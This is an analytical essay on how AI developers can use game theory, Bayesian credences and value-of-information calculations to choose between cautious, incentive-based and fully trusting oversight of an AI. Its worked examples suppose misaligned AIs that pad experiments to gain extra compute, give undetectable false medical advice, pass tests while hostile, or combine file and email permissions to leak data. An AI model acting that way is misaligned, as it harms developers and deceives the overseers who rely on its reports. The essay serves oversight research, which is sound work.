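# What evidence about an AI's goals is worth when choosing between cautious and cooperative strategies

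## The decision and three ways to play it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly hand whole tasks to their systems, and each time they must decide how closely to supervise them. What a system does with less supervision depends on its goals, meaning the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. Developers shape those goals indirectly, through training, and cannot simply read them off the finished system. Research on AI alignment tries to make an AI's goals match its developer's and to find out whether they do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses, supplies rules for acting while the developer is still unsure whether the goals match, but these rules conflict. To choose among them, the developer needs some idea of how likely it is that the AI shares the developer's goals, and evidence about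 the AI's goals is useful to the extent that it changes the choice.

Suppose a company wants an AI to run six weeks of experiments on a cheaper way of training models, using the company's own computers. Staff could approve every step and rerun every result, which would be safe but slow. They could check a random sample of the AI's work and otherwise let it run the experiments itself. Or they could give it the budget, the passwords and the source code, and read the report at the end. The last option gets the most out of a helpful AI, but it also exposes the company to an AI that has other goals and behaved just as a helpful one would until the handover.

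### Three types of AI

An *aligned AI* has goals that match the developer's, so it uses whatever trust it receives to help. A *partly opposed AI* acts on its own goals, which conflict with the developer's on some matters and coincide on others. In the research project, it might want good results because they bring it more projects, but also want more computing time than the work needs and pad its experiments to get it. A *hostile AI* acts to minimise the developer's payoff. An AI counts as hostile, even if it bears no malice, when everything it gains on the matter at stake is something the developer loses. *Misaligned* describes any AI that is not aligned; in examples with only two types, it means the hostile one.

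The developer does not know which of the three types it has, so it assigns each a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The three credences sum to one.

Such beliefs are hard to put into a game because they depend on each other. The developer's best choice depends on what it believes about the AI's goals, the AI's best choice depends on what it believes the developer believes, the developer's depends on what it believes about that, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed the theory's slow progress to this regress and avoided it by supposing that a lottery takes place before the game begins. The lottery draws a "type" for each player, which fixes what that player wants and knows. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery. In his example, two firms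 compete on price without knowing each other's costs, and each firm is treated as a random draw from a population of possible firms, some with high costs and some with low. Uncertainty about the rival's payoffs then becomes uncertainty about the result of a random draw, which ordinary game theory can handle. Each player assigns probabilities to whatever it does not know and maximises its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

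In the research project, the device treats the AI as a random draw from the systems that training might have produced. This population is imaginary, so nobody can count its members to find the probabilities, but Harsanyi's model allows them to be a player's personal estimates, as revealed by the player's choices. Harsanyi also showed that uncertainty about what an opponent can do reduces to uncertainty about what it wants, because a strategy that a player lacks can be analyzed as one with a payoff so low that the player would never use it. A developer unsure whether its AI can break out of a restricted computer can therefore represent that doubt by adding more types of AI to the model. A drawback of the device's basic form is that it assumes the AI knows the probabilities too, and so knows how suspicious the developer is before it acts.

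### Three strategies

The developer moves first, deciding what the AI may access and who checks its work. The AI then chooses the behaviour that suits its type. The developer's payoff is u(s, t) when it uses strategy s and the AI responds with behaviour t. Each of the three strategies is the best s under a different assumption about t.

*Cautious play*, which game theorists call the maxmin or maximin strategy, assumes the worst reply. For each s, the developer finds the lowest value of u(s, t) over all possible replies t, then picks the s with the highest such value. This calculation uses only the developer's own payoffs, so the developer doesn't need a theory of what the AI wants.

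*Equilibrium play* assumes the AI will reply in its own interest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Since the developer moves first, it works out which reply to each s would serve the AI best, then picks the s that gives the developer the highest payoff after that reply. In the research project, the developer might check just enough experiments that the AI would lose more in future work by padding them than it would gain from the extra computing time. To find that level of checking, the developer needs to estimate the AI's payoffs as well as its own.

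In *cooperative play*, the developer assumes the AI will give the most helpful reply, and picks the s with the highest best-case u(s, t). This trust leads to a good outcome only if the AI shares the developer's goal, or has other goals but keeps to an agreement.

### Where cautious and equilibrium play coincide

Cautious play and equilibrium play coincide in *zero-sum* games, where one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. A developer facing a hostile AI is in such a game. Suppose the AI hides a flaw in one of two files, and the developer has time to inspect only one. The developer gets 1 for finding the flaw and −1 for missing it, and the AI gets the opposite. Whichever side can predict the other's choice wins. If the developer picks a file by tossing a coin, it averages 0 whatever the AI does. If the AI also tosses a coin, no inspection plan can give the developer an average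 above 0. So 0 is both the most the developer can guarantee itself and the least the AI can hold it to.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game if the players may randomise, a result called the *minimax theorem*. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, a doctoral thesis on programs for games such as poker, Schmid (2021) uses the theorem to show that maxmin and equilibrium strategies are the same in the games it covers.

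In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the developer's strategy is a maxmin strategy. The AI's best reply is also the worst one for the developer, so the developer's payoff is already the worst case of its strategy. If another strategy had a better worst case, the developer could gain by switching, and the pair would not be an equilibrium. Conversely, if both sides play maxmin, the pair is an equilibrium. By the theorem, if the most the developer can guarantee itself is v, the AI can guarantee itself −v. The two payoffs sum to zero, so each side gets exactly its guarantee, and neither can gain by switching because the other's guarantee caps its payoff.

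This argument relies on the inference that what is best for the AI is worst for the developer, which fails when their interests conflict only in part. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. A maxmin driver, who chooses the option with the best worst case, always swerves because that guarantees at least −1. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each swerves with probability 0.9, which gives the other driver the same average payoff from swerving as from driving on. The maxmin driver is guarding against an opponent who would rather crash than yield, even though the opponent would also get −10 from a crash.

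The gap can be much wider. In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender guards one of three targets against an attacker. The equilibrium defence guards them with probabilities of about 31, 47 and 22 per cent. The maxmin defence uses probabilities of about 61, 1 and 37 per cent, so it almost never guards the target that the equilibrium defence guards most often.

Equilibrium play is not always better than caution when the game is not zero-sum. The usual textbook argument for equilibrium play is that an equilibrium gives each player at least as much as its maxmin strategy guarantees. But a cautious player often receives more than that guarantee, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. Chicken is a mild example. Two drivers who both swerve out of caution get 0 each, while two who both randomise as the equilibrium prescribes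 average −0.1. The paper also constructs games in which mutual caution leaves both players better off than every equilibrium does. It proves that this ranking survives small changes in the payoffs, and that such games exist as soon as one player has two actions and the other has three.

This applies less to a developer than it first appears, because these are games in which neither player sees the other's choice before making its own. If the developer moves first, the AI can see the arrangement, and the developer is right about the AI's interests, then equilibrium play cannot do worse than cautious play against a partly opposed AI. The developer considered cautious play too, and would have chosen it if it did better. The last condition is the weak point. An equilibrium strategy fitted to the wrong payoffs carries no guarantee, and Ganzfried notes that an opponent who is neither foolish nor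 malicious can wreck it just by understanding the game differently. Games also often have several equilibria, and two players who aim at different ones can both get less than cautious play would have guaranteed them.

### The payoffs

The table gives the developer's payoff from each strategy after each type of AI has responded to it. A payoff of 0 means the developer neither gains nor loses. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured such payoffs, and a real developer would have to supply its own.

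| Developer's strategy | Aligned AI | Partly opposed AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious play | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Equilibrium play | 7 | 6 | −30 |
| Cooperative play | 10 | −20 | −90 |

Each strategy is the best one against exactly one type of AI. With an aligned AI, cooperative play earns 10, and checks would only slow the work down. With a partly opposed AI, equilibrium play earns 6 because the checks make honest work the AI's most profitable option. Cooperative play loses 20 because the AI uses the company's resources for its own ends, and the table assumes no agreement restrains it. With a hostile AI, the best available result is 0, from cautious play. Equilibrium play loses 30 because its checks work by making misconduct unprofitable, and an AI that wants only to harm the company doesn't mind losing future work. Cooperative play gives the hostile AI full access, which makes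 the loss three times as large.

A hostile AI picks the reply that is worst for the developer, so the hostile column contains the worst outcome of each strategy: 0, −30 and −90. Cautious play is the maxmin choice because its worst outcome, 0, is the highest of these. Randomising among the three strategies does not raise it, since any mixture averages 0 with negative numbers. This is consistent with the minimax theorem, because the game against a hostile AI is zero-sum and cautious play is its equilibrium strategy. The row labelled "equilibrium play" refers to the equilibrium with a partly opposed AI.

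A developer that treats an aligned AI with full caution gives up 6, while one that fully trusts a hostile AI ends up 90 worse off than it would have with caution. Caution may still be the worse choice, because the smaller loss may be far more likely. A Bayesian developer therefore compares the average payoff in each row, weighted by its credences in the three types. Setting two of these averages equal gives the credence at which one strategy overtakes the other.

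In a formal model, as in the table, more trust raises the best case and lowers the worst. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who uses an AI to decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. The designer knows that 40 per cent of patients would benefit, but not which ones. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who would benefit, −1 for treating one who wouldn't, and 0 for not treating. The designer shows the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how the attribute relates to benefit. In the best case, the smaller group contains everyone who would benefit and the AI reports this, so the average payoff is 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the facts are the same, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group would benefit and nobody in the smaller one would. Two thirds of 60 is 40, so the false report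 is consistent with everything the designer can check. The designer treats the larger group, nobody in it benefits, and the average payoff is −0.6. Ignoring the AI and treating no one yields 0 in either case.

Trusting the AI therefore yields either 0.4 or −0.6, compared with a certain 0 for not trusting it. These are outer bounds, since Fudenberg and Liang assume that the unknown facts, too, are as favourable or as harmful as they can be. Unlike the table, their model has only two types of AI, one perfectly aligned and one with exactly opposite preferences, so it leaves out an AI that checks and incentives could keep honest. But it also lets the designer trust the AI by degrees, by showing it an attribute that singles out a small segment of the patients. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, an attribute that separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest lets a misaligned AI cause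 at most 1 per cent of patients to receive treatment they don't need, and lets an aligned AI do correspondingly little good. As the designer gives the worst case more weight, it lets the AI influence fewer groups of patients.

Ganzfried's "safe equilibrium" also allows for degrees of trust. It assumes an opponent who tries to hurt the other player with some fixed probability and otherwise pursues its own interest, which is equivalent to a random draw between a hostile type and a partly opposed one. In the three-target game, when the probability of hostility is between 0.314 and 0.569, the best defence is a third mixture, different from both the equilibrium and maxmin strategies. The three rows of the table are therefore best read as points on a scale. For example, a company could approve every step in the first week and fewer in the second, or let the AI run experiments freely but withhold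 passwords from it.

### How evidence changes the credences

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 0.2 that an AI is misaligned leaves 0.8 that it is aligned, which makes odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a multiplication:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result if the AI is misaligned, divided by its probability if the AI is aligned. A ratio above 1 raises the credence in misalignment, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. The credence in misalignment after a result equals the credence before it, times the probability of the result under misalignment, divided by the overall probability of the result. The credence in alignment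 has the same form, so dividing the first expression by the second cancels the overall probability, which is usually the hardest part to estimate.

Suppose a developer puts the odds that an AI is misaligned at 1 to 4 and uses a test that 30 per cent of misaligned AIs and 90 per cent of aligned ones pass. If the AI passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.9, or one third, so the odds become 1 to 12 and the credence in misalignment falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such AIs, 60 of the 200 misaligned ones and 720 of the 800 aligned ones pass, so about 8 per cent of those that pass are misaligned. If the AI fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.1, or 7, so the odds become 7 to 4 and the credence rises to about 64 per cent. The developer needs both pass rates to interpret the result, because a test that every AI passes has a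 likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

With three types, the developer multiplies each credence by the probability of the result under that type, then rescales the three products so that they sum to one. A test may distinguish some types but not others. If partly opposed AIs pass as often as aligned ones, a pass doesn't change the odds between those two types, even if the test catches every hostile AI. Likelihood ratios from separate results can be multiplied if the results are independent given the AI's type, so two such passes with a ratio of one third each give a combined ratio of one ninth. Running the same test twice on an AI that has learned how to pass it adds almost no evidence.

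Developers draw on three sources for such results. In an evaluation, they put the AI in situations they have designed and record what it does. A track record is what the AI did in earlier work that mattered. Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside the system, hoping to learn its goals without relying on its behaviour alone.

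## The credence at which to change strategy

A developer might use Bayes' rule to calculate an 8 per cent chance that its AI is misaligned, but whether that is low enough to justify trusting the AI depends on the payoffs. For any two strategies, the *switching credence* is the credence in misalignment at which both have the same expected payoff. The more trusting strategy does better on average below that credence, and the more cautious one above it.

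### Two types of AI

Suppose the AI is either aligned or hostile, and the developer chooses between cooperative and cautious play. Let p be the credence that the AI is hostile. Let G be the gain from cooperating with an aligned AI, meaning how much more cooperative play earns than cautious play would. Let L be the loss from cooperating with a hostile one, again compared with cautious play. A developer that cooperates gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so cooperation is better on average when

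**(1 − p)G > pL**

Moving pG to the right-hand side gives G > p(G + L), and dividing by G + L gives the rule:

**cooperate when p < G / (G + L)**

In the payoff table, cooperative play earns 10 from an aligned AI and cautious play earns 4, so G is 6. Against a hostile AI, cooperative play earns −90 and cautious play earns 0, so L is 90. The credence in hostility at which to switch is therefore 6/96, or 6.25 per cent. At that credence, both strategies have an expected payoff of 3.75.

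In terms of odds, cooperation is the better choice when p/(1 − p) < G/L, and in the example G/L is 1/15. A developer that starts at odds of 1 to 4 therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio below 4/15, or about 0.27, to switch to cooperation. One pass on a test with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 lowers the odds only to 1 to 12, but two independent passes lower them to 1 to 36, which is enough.

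Only the ratio of L to G matters, so the developer doesn't need to measure payoffs in any particular unit. If the loss from betrayal equals the gain from trust, the switching credence is 1/2. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it is 1/100. When L is much larger than G, the switching credence is close to G/L, so a developer that underestimates the loss by half will set its switching credence about twice as high as it should. Misjudging the payoffs by a factor of two matters as much as misjudging the strength of the evidence by a similar factor.

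### Three strategies and three types

Equilibrium play can be the best strategy even if the AI can only be aligned or hostile. Compared with caution, it gains 3 if the AI is aligned and loses 30 if it is hostile, so the two strategies break even when the credence that the AI is hostile is 3/33, or 1/11. Switching from equilibrium play to cooperation gains another 3 or loses another 60, so those two break even at 3/63, or 1/21. Between 1/21 and 1/11, equilibrium play beats both alternatives. The threshold of 1/16 between caution and cooperation falls inside that range, so it matters only to a developer that can't vary how much it checks the AI's work. At a credence of 1/16, equilibrium play averages about 4.7, against 3.75 for the other two.

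Now let a, b and h be the credences that the AI is aligned, partly opposed and hostile. The expected payoffs are:

- cautious play: 4a + 3b
- equilibrium play: 7a + 6b − 30h
- cooperative play: 10a − 20b − 90h

Equilibrium play beats cautious play when 3a + 3b > 30h. Since a + b = 1 − h, this simplifies to h < 1/11. The developer doesn't need to know how likely the AI is to be partly opposed rather than aligned, because equilibrium play earns 3 more than caution with either type and does worse only with a hostile AI.

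Cooperative play beats equilibrium play when

**3a > 26b + 60h**

Here the developer has to worry about partly opposed AIs, because cooperation gives up the checks that kept them honest. Substituting 1 − b − h for a turns the condition into 29b + 63h < 3. If the developer has ruled out hostility, it should cooperate when b is below 3/29, about 10 per cent. If it has ruled out partial opposition, it should cooperate when h is below 1/21, about 5 per cent.

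A single figure for a developer's confidence that its AI is aligned can therefore be useless for choosing a strategy. The three developers in the table below are each 90 per cent confident that their AI is aligned. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 10 per cent, yet each should choose a different strategy.

| Aligned | Partly opposed | Hostile | Cautious play | Equilibrium play | Cooperative play |
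|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 3.9 | 6.9 | **7.0** |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 3.75 | **5.1** | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | **3.6** | 3.3 | 0 |

With these payoffs, cautious play is best only when h is above 1/11, cooperative play is best only when h is below 1/21, and equilibrium play is best in between. A developer that gradually becomes less worried about hostility will therefore switch from cautious to equilibrium play before it switches to cooperative play.

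### An opponent who may be hostile

The payoff table fixes how each type of AI responds to each strategy. In many games, a self-interested opponent would also adjust to how likely the other side thinks a hostile opponent is. Ganzfried's safe equilibrium allows for this by making our strategy the best reply to an opponent who is hostile with probability ε and otherwise self-interested, while each kind of opponent plays its own best reply to our strategy. Ganzfried proves that every finite game has a safe equilibrium for every value of ε. When ε is 0, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when ε is 1, our strategy is the maxmin strategy.

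In Chicken, where two drivers approach a single-lane bridge, Ganzfried finds that the switch comes at ε = 0.1, and the formula for the switching credence explains why. Driving straight instead of swerving gains 1 if the other driver swerves (1 instead of 0) and loses 9 if the other driver goes straight (−10 instead of −1). G/(G + L) is therefore 1/10, so a driver should always swerve if the other goes straight more than 10 per cent of the time. Hostile drivers always go straight, so if more than 10 per cent of opponents are hostile, swerving is the best choice whatever self-interested opponents do. If fewer are hostile, self-interested opponents go straight just often enough to bring the total up to 10 per cent, and swerving with probability 0.9 remains an equilibrium strategy.

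The game with three targets is similar but has an intermediate stage. Ganzfried's payoffs imply that, in equilibrium, a self-interested attacker chooses target 1 about 31.4 per cent of the time. A hostile attacker facing the equilibrium defence always chooses target 1, because the defender stands to lose most there. While ε is below 0.314, self-interested attackers offset the hostile ones by choosing target 1 less often, so the overall pattern of attacks stays the same and the equilibrium defence still holds. Between 0.314 and 0.569, they can no longer fully offset them, and the defender has to move guards towards target 1. The best defence then covers the three targets with probabilities of about 44, 37 and 19 per cent. Above 0.569, the defender should adopt the maxmin defence.

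The worst average result is about −3.1 for the equilibrium defence, −1.8 for the intermediate one and −1.0 for maxmin, the fully cautious one. The intermediate defence therefore provides more than half of the extra protection that maxmin does.

### An AI that influences only some decisions

A developer can also hedge by limiting what the AI is able to influence, as the designer does in the medical model of Fudenberg and Liang, where 40 per cent of patients would benefit from a treatment. The designer gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. One interpretation that Fudenberg and Liang offer is that α is the probability that the AI is misaligned. They show that three choices are enough to cover every value of α:

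- *Distrust.* The designer shows the AI nothing and treats nobody, since most patients would not benefit. The payoff is 0 in either case.
- *Hedge.* The designer shows the AI an attribute that separates just under a fifth of the patients from the rest. The payoff is about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.
- *Trust.* The designer shows the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. The payoff is 0.4 at best and −0.6 at worst.

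The limit of one fifth depends on which lies a misaligned AI can tell without being detected. The designer treats a group only if the AI reports that at least half of it would benefit. If the larger group contains more than 80 per cent of the patients, half of it is more than 40 per cent of all patients, and the designer knows that only 40 per cent would benefit. The AI cannot make that claim about the larger group without revealing that it is lying, so the most it can do is have the smaller group treated unnecessarily. If the larger group contains less than 80 per cent of the patients, the AI can lie about either group undetected.

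Hedging averages 0.2 − 0.4α and trust averages 0.4 − α. Trust is therefore best when α is below 1/3, hedging between 1/3 and 1/2, and distrust above 1/2.

Partial trust helps only if it also limits how the AI can lie. An attribute that separates 30 per cent of the patients is a worse compromise between hedging and trust than tossing a coin to choose between them. Its payoff is 0.3 at best and −0.5 at worst, while the coin toss averages 0.3 at best and −0.4 at worst. The 30 per cent attribute is therefore the wrong choice whatever the designer believes about the AI.

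These thresholds are far above 1/16 because the possible losses and gains are closer in size. Moving from distrust to hedging risks 0.2 to gain 0.2, so the switching credence is 1/2. Moving from hedging to trust risks another 0.4 to gain another 0.2, so the switching credence is 1/3. In the payoff table, cooperation risks 90 to gain 6, which gives 1/16. The designer in the medical example would also stop using the AI at a weight of 1/16 if an unneeded treatment caused a loss of 15 instead of 1. A developer should not borrow a threshold from a model or another company without checking that the stakes are similar.

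### Handing over every decision

The games so far each involve one decision with known stakes, but a company that hands an AI a whole job often does not know what decisions the job will involve. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) conference, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when someone should be willing to let an agent make whatever decisions come up, which they call universal delegation.

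Even if the person and the agent share the same values, universal delegation requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust, which means that whenever the person learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. For any beliefs and values she thinks the agent might have, if she would prefer any option to another after learning that the agent had exactly those beliefs and values, the agent must prefer that option too. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment. Their proof assumes that both sides maximise expected payoff and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, which may not be true of real AI systems.

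The switching formula gives an intuition for why the condition is so strict. Someone who delegates every decision also delegates those in which L is far larger than G. For any credence in hostility above zero, some possible decision has a lower switching credence.

Delegating a particular kind of decision is much less demanding, because better information can make up for some misalignment. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can take what is inside or leave the box shut for 0. On her own she always opens it and averages 2. If she delegates, Bob learns one value that is not in the box before he decides. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would raise her average to about 2.33. But he also gets either a bonus of 4 or a penalty of 3 for opening the box, and Alice doesn't know which. This lowers her average under delegation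 to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If the penalty were 1, her average would be about 2.17 and she should delegate. She should also delegate if Bob could see what the box contains, because her average would then be above 3.

The agent's *reach*, the set of options open to it, can also make up for misalignment. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and averages about 0.67 per box. Bob has the same beliefs and values but also has access to two better boxes, so he averages 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating even if Bob kept 1 for himself each time. Herrmann and colleagues argue that delegating even to an agent that tries to minimise her payoff makes sense if its worst option is better for her than her own best one.

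This exception probably helps a developer less than it helps Alice, because Bob's extra boxes contain only gains. An AI that can read a whole codebase in an hour, or act on thousands of machines at once, has both good and harmful options that the company's staff lack. Greater reach therefore raises both G and L, and Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can make things much worse. It favours delegation only where the developer can give the AI the good options without the harmful ones.

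### Whether equilibrium play earns more than caution

The case for leaving cautious play depends on equilibrium play earning more when the AI is not hostile. Some game theorists have doubted this for a class of games that Harsanyi called *unprofitable*, in which players get no more in equilibrium than they could have guaranteed themselves. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss an example of his from 1964. A player chooses between two rows and earns 3 or 0 in the top row and 1 or 2 in the bottom row, depending on whether the opponent picks the first or second column. In equilibrium the player chooses the top row with probability 0.8 and averages 1.5, but the same strategy averages only 0.4 if the opponent always picks the second column. The maxmin strategy, which chooses the top row with probability 0.25, averages 1.5 whatever the opponent does.

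Harsanyi thought that maxmin was the rational choice in such games. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler leaned the same way in 1972, according to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, who also quote Aumann's later remark that it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". The switching formula supports the same choice. If equilibrium play gains nothing, G is 0, so the switching credence is also 0, and a developer who thinks hostility is at all possible should stay with caution.

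Caution looks even better in the games that Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct. In one game with three actions per player, two players who follow the equilibrium strategy average 5.75 each, while two cautious players average 6.125. The cautious strategy also guarantees 5.5, while the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2.5.

However, a developer can't rely on the 6.125, because it depends on the AI being cautious too. The developer's own caution guarantees only 5.5, which is less than the equilibrium payoff, and a hostile AI would keep it to that payoff. Caution also isn't the best reply to a cautious AI, since a developer that knew its AI would play the maxmin strategy could get about 7.6 in this game by choosing the second of its three actions. Nor does the result favour caution in general. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that the opposite ranking, in which an equilibrium is better for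 both players than mutual caution, also survives small changes in the payoffs.

The order of play matters more than any of this. Ganzfried's game with three targets shows how much a developer can gain by moving first. If both sides choose at once, the defender averages about −0.96 in equilibrium, the same as the maxmin defence guarantees. Equilibrium play therefore gains the defender nothing over caution, as in Harsanyi's example.

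Now suppose the defender announces how often it will guard each target, but not which one it will guard on a given day. It could guard target 2 with probability 0.53 and target 3 with probability 0.47, and leave target 1 unguarded. With Ganzfried's payoffs, a self-interested attacker does slightly better by attacking target 2 than target 1, and the defender averages 0.59, about 1.55 more than it gets by being cautious. A hostile attacker would attack target 1 and leave the defender with −6.88, about 5.92 less than it gets by being cautious. The switching credence is 1.55/(1.55 + 5.92), or about 21 per cent.

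The doubts about equilibrium play are therefore best understood as doubts about G. They are serious when the developer cannot commit to its checks or the AI cannot observe those checks. If the developer can make its checks known and the AI responds in its own interest, equilibrium play can earn a premium, as it does in the payoff table. But that premium can be fragile. In the example, the attacker prefers target 2 by so little (3.23 against 3.12) that a small mistake about its payoffs would send it to target 1, which is unguarded.

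### Catastrophic losses

Another worry is that the formula rules out trust whenever the worst outcome is bad enough. If G stays at 6 and L rises from 90 to 9 million, the switching credence falls from 1/16 to about 1 in 1.5 million. Evidence is unlikely to lower a credence that far. If a developer starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the AI is hostile, and one hostile AI in a hundred could pass every test the developer can devise, no number of passes would bring the odds below 1 to 400. With a large enough loss, the developer should never leave cautious play, and gathering evidence would be pointless.

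L is smaller than the size of the catastrophe because it measures how much worse off the developer is, on average, for trusting a hostile AI instead of treating it with caution. If a disaster would be a loss of 9,000, and a hostile AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing it with full access and no chance under full caution, L is 90. If the chance under full caution is instead 0.5 per cent, for example because staff approve steps they don't understand, L is 45.

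Caution can also do harm, and that harm can grow with the stakes. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, a designer who distrusts the AI treats nobody, so the two fifths of patients who would have benefited go without. If the treatment saves lives, that is also a catastrophe. G should include any harm that an aligned AI would have prevented. If G and L both become a hundred times larger, the switching credence does not change. The worry is justified when the possible loss is a disaster and the possible gain is modest. Many decisions about AI access are probably like this. For example, a company that gives an AI its passwords may only save some staff time.

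For such decisions, the more useful reply is to divide trust into separate choices. A developer can grant some permissions and withhold others, and each permission has its own switching credence. Suppose the company in the research project has a credence of 5 per cent that its AI is hostile and 95 per cent that it is aligned. It is considering three permissions, with the illustrative gains and losses shown in the table.

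| Permission | G | L | Switching credence | Average gain at 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summarise results, which staff then check | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.75 |
| Run experiments on isolated computers | 3 | 30 | 9% | 1.35 |
| Hold passwords to the company's network | 2 | 200 | 1% | −8.1 |

If the company had to grant all the permissions or none, G would be 6 and L would be 234, so the switching credence would be 2.5 per cent and the company would be right to refuse. If it decides on each permission separately, it can grant the first two and keep two thirds of the possible gain, because the danger of the passwords no longer rules out the other permissions.

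The designer in Fudenberg and Liang's model also trusts the AI more with some groups of patients than with others. In one example, the designer already knows that 65 per cent of one group need treatment and 52 per cent of another. By their formula, the designer should stop fully trusting the AI's advice at a weight of 12.5 per cent for the first group and about 48 per cent for the second. The second group is so evenly divided that the designer's own data are nearly useless, so good advice is worth more there.

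Deciding on permissions separately works only if the loss from misusing one doesn't depend on which others the AI has. A hostile AI might cause a loss of 5 by misusing permission to read confidential files, and the same loss by misusing permission to send email outside the company. An AI with both could send the files to anyone, and the combined loss might be 200. If each permission brings a gain of 2, the switching credence is about 29 per cent for each one alone but about 2 per cent for the pair. A developer that approves them one by one can end up taking a combined risk it would have refused. It should therefore work out the switching credence for everything the AI will be able to do at once, including what its existing permissions allow.

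## What a piece of evidence is worth before it is gathered

A developer that knows its switching credence knows how to act on a test result, but it must first decide whether to run the test. Testing might occupy a team of researchers for weeks while the AI sits idle. The *value of information* is the expected gain in payoff from seeing a piece of evidence before choosing a strategy. To calculate it, the developer works out what it would do after each possible result, how well that would turn out on average, and how likely the result is. It then subtracts what it would expect to get by choosing straight away:

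**value of information = expected payoff of choosing after the result − expected payoff of the best choice now**

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed this calculation for business decisions. Their *expected value of perfect information* is the gain from learning the truth for certain before choosing. Their *expected value of sample information* is the gain from a real experiment, whose results are imperfect evidence of the truth. In 1967, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Ronald Howard instead measured the value of information as the most that a decision-maker should pay for it. The two measures can differ for someone who dislikes risk, but they agree for the payoff table, where only averages matter. A test with an expected gain of 2 is therefore worth running if running it lowers the payoff by less than 2.

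Evidence that could not change the choice is worth nothing, however accurate it is. In *Value of Information Four Examples*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Vaniver describes finding a tick and looking into a blood test for Lyme disease. The medical advice was not to test people who had no symptoms after 30 days. False positives are common enough that treatment might not be worthwhile even after a positive result, so the test would change nothing.

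Some AI developers commit in advance to letting test results affect their decisions. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, under which a model with certain dangerous capabilities can go on general release only after a governance body accepts the case that it is safe. That rule concerns a model's capabilities rather than its goals, but a test of goals needs a similar link to a decision.

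### Perfect information

Suppose again that the AI is either aligned or hostile, and that the developer can play only cautiously or cooperatively. Then G is 6, L is 90, and the switching value of p, the credence in hostility, is 1/16.

If p is above 1/16, the developer will play cautiously unless it learns more. Discovering that the AI is hostile would not change that choice. Discovering that it is aligned would lead the developer to cooperate and gain G. The chance that the AI is aligned is 1 − p, so perfect information is worth **(1 − p)G**.

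When p is below 1/16, the developer will cooperate if it learns nothing more. Only learning that the AI is hostile would change that decision, and the change would save the developer L. Perfect information is therefore worth pL.

At a credence of 20 per cent, perfect information is worth 0.8 × 6, or 4.8. At 1 per cent, it is worth 0.01 × 90, or 0.9. Its value peaks at 5.63 at the switching credence, where the two formulas give the same result.

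Evidence is most valuable when the developer is indifferent between its options. At a probability of 1/16, caution and cooperation have the same expected payoff, but one of them is a mistake that would lower the payoff by either 6 or 90. Vaniver argues that learning more about a borderline case is "necessarily" worth little because the options are about equally good, but this is true only if the options would still be close once the developer knew the truth.

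No test can be worth more than the value of perfect information, which is easy to calculate because it doesn't depend on how any test performs. A developer at 20 per cent can reject any test that costs more than 4.8, however accurate it is.

### An imperfect test

A test's *sensitivity* is the chance that it flags a misaligned AI, and its *false-alarm rate* is the chance that it flags an aligned one. A *clean result* is one in which nothing suspicious turned up.

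Take a developer whose credence in hostility is 20 per cent, and a test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Of 1,000 such AIs, 800 are aligned and 200 are hostile. The test gives a clean result for 720 of the aligned ones and 20 of the hostile ones. A clean result therefore lowers the credence in hostility to 20/740, or 2.7 per cent, and the developer cooperates. Compared with caution, it gains 6 from each of the 720 aligned AIs and loses 90 on each of the 20 hostile ones:

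720 × 6 − 20 × 90 = 4,320 − 1,800 = 2,520

After a flag, the developer plays cautiously, as it would have without the test. The test is therefore worth 2.52 per AI, a little over half the 4.8 that perfect information would be worth.

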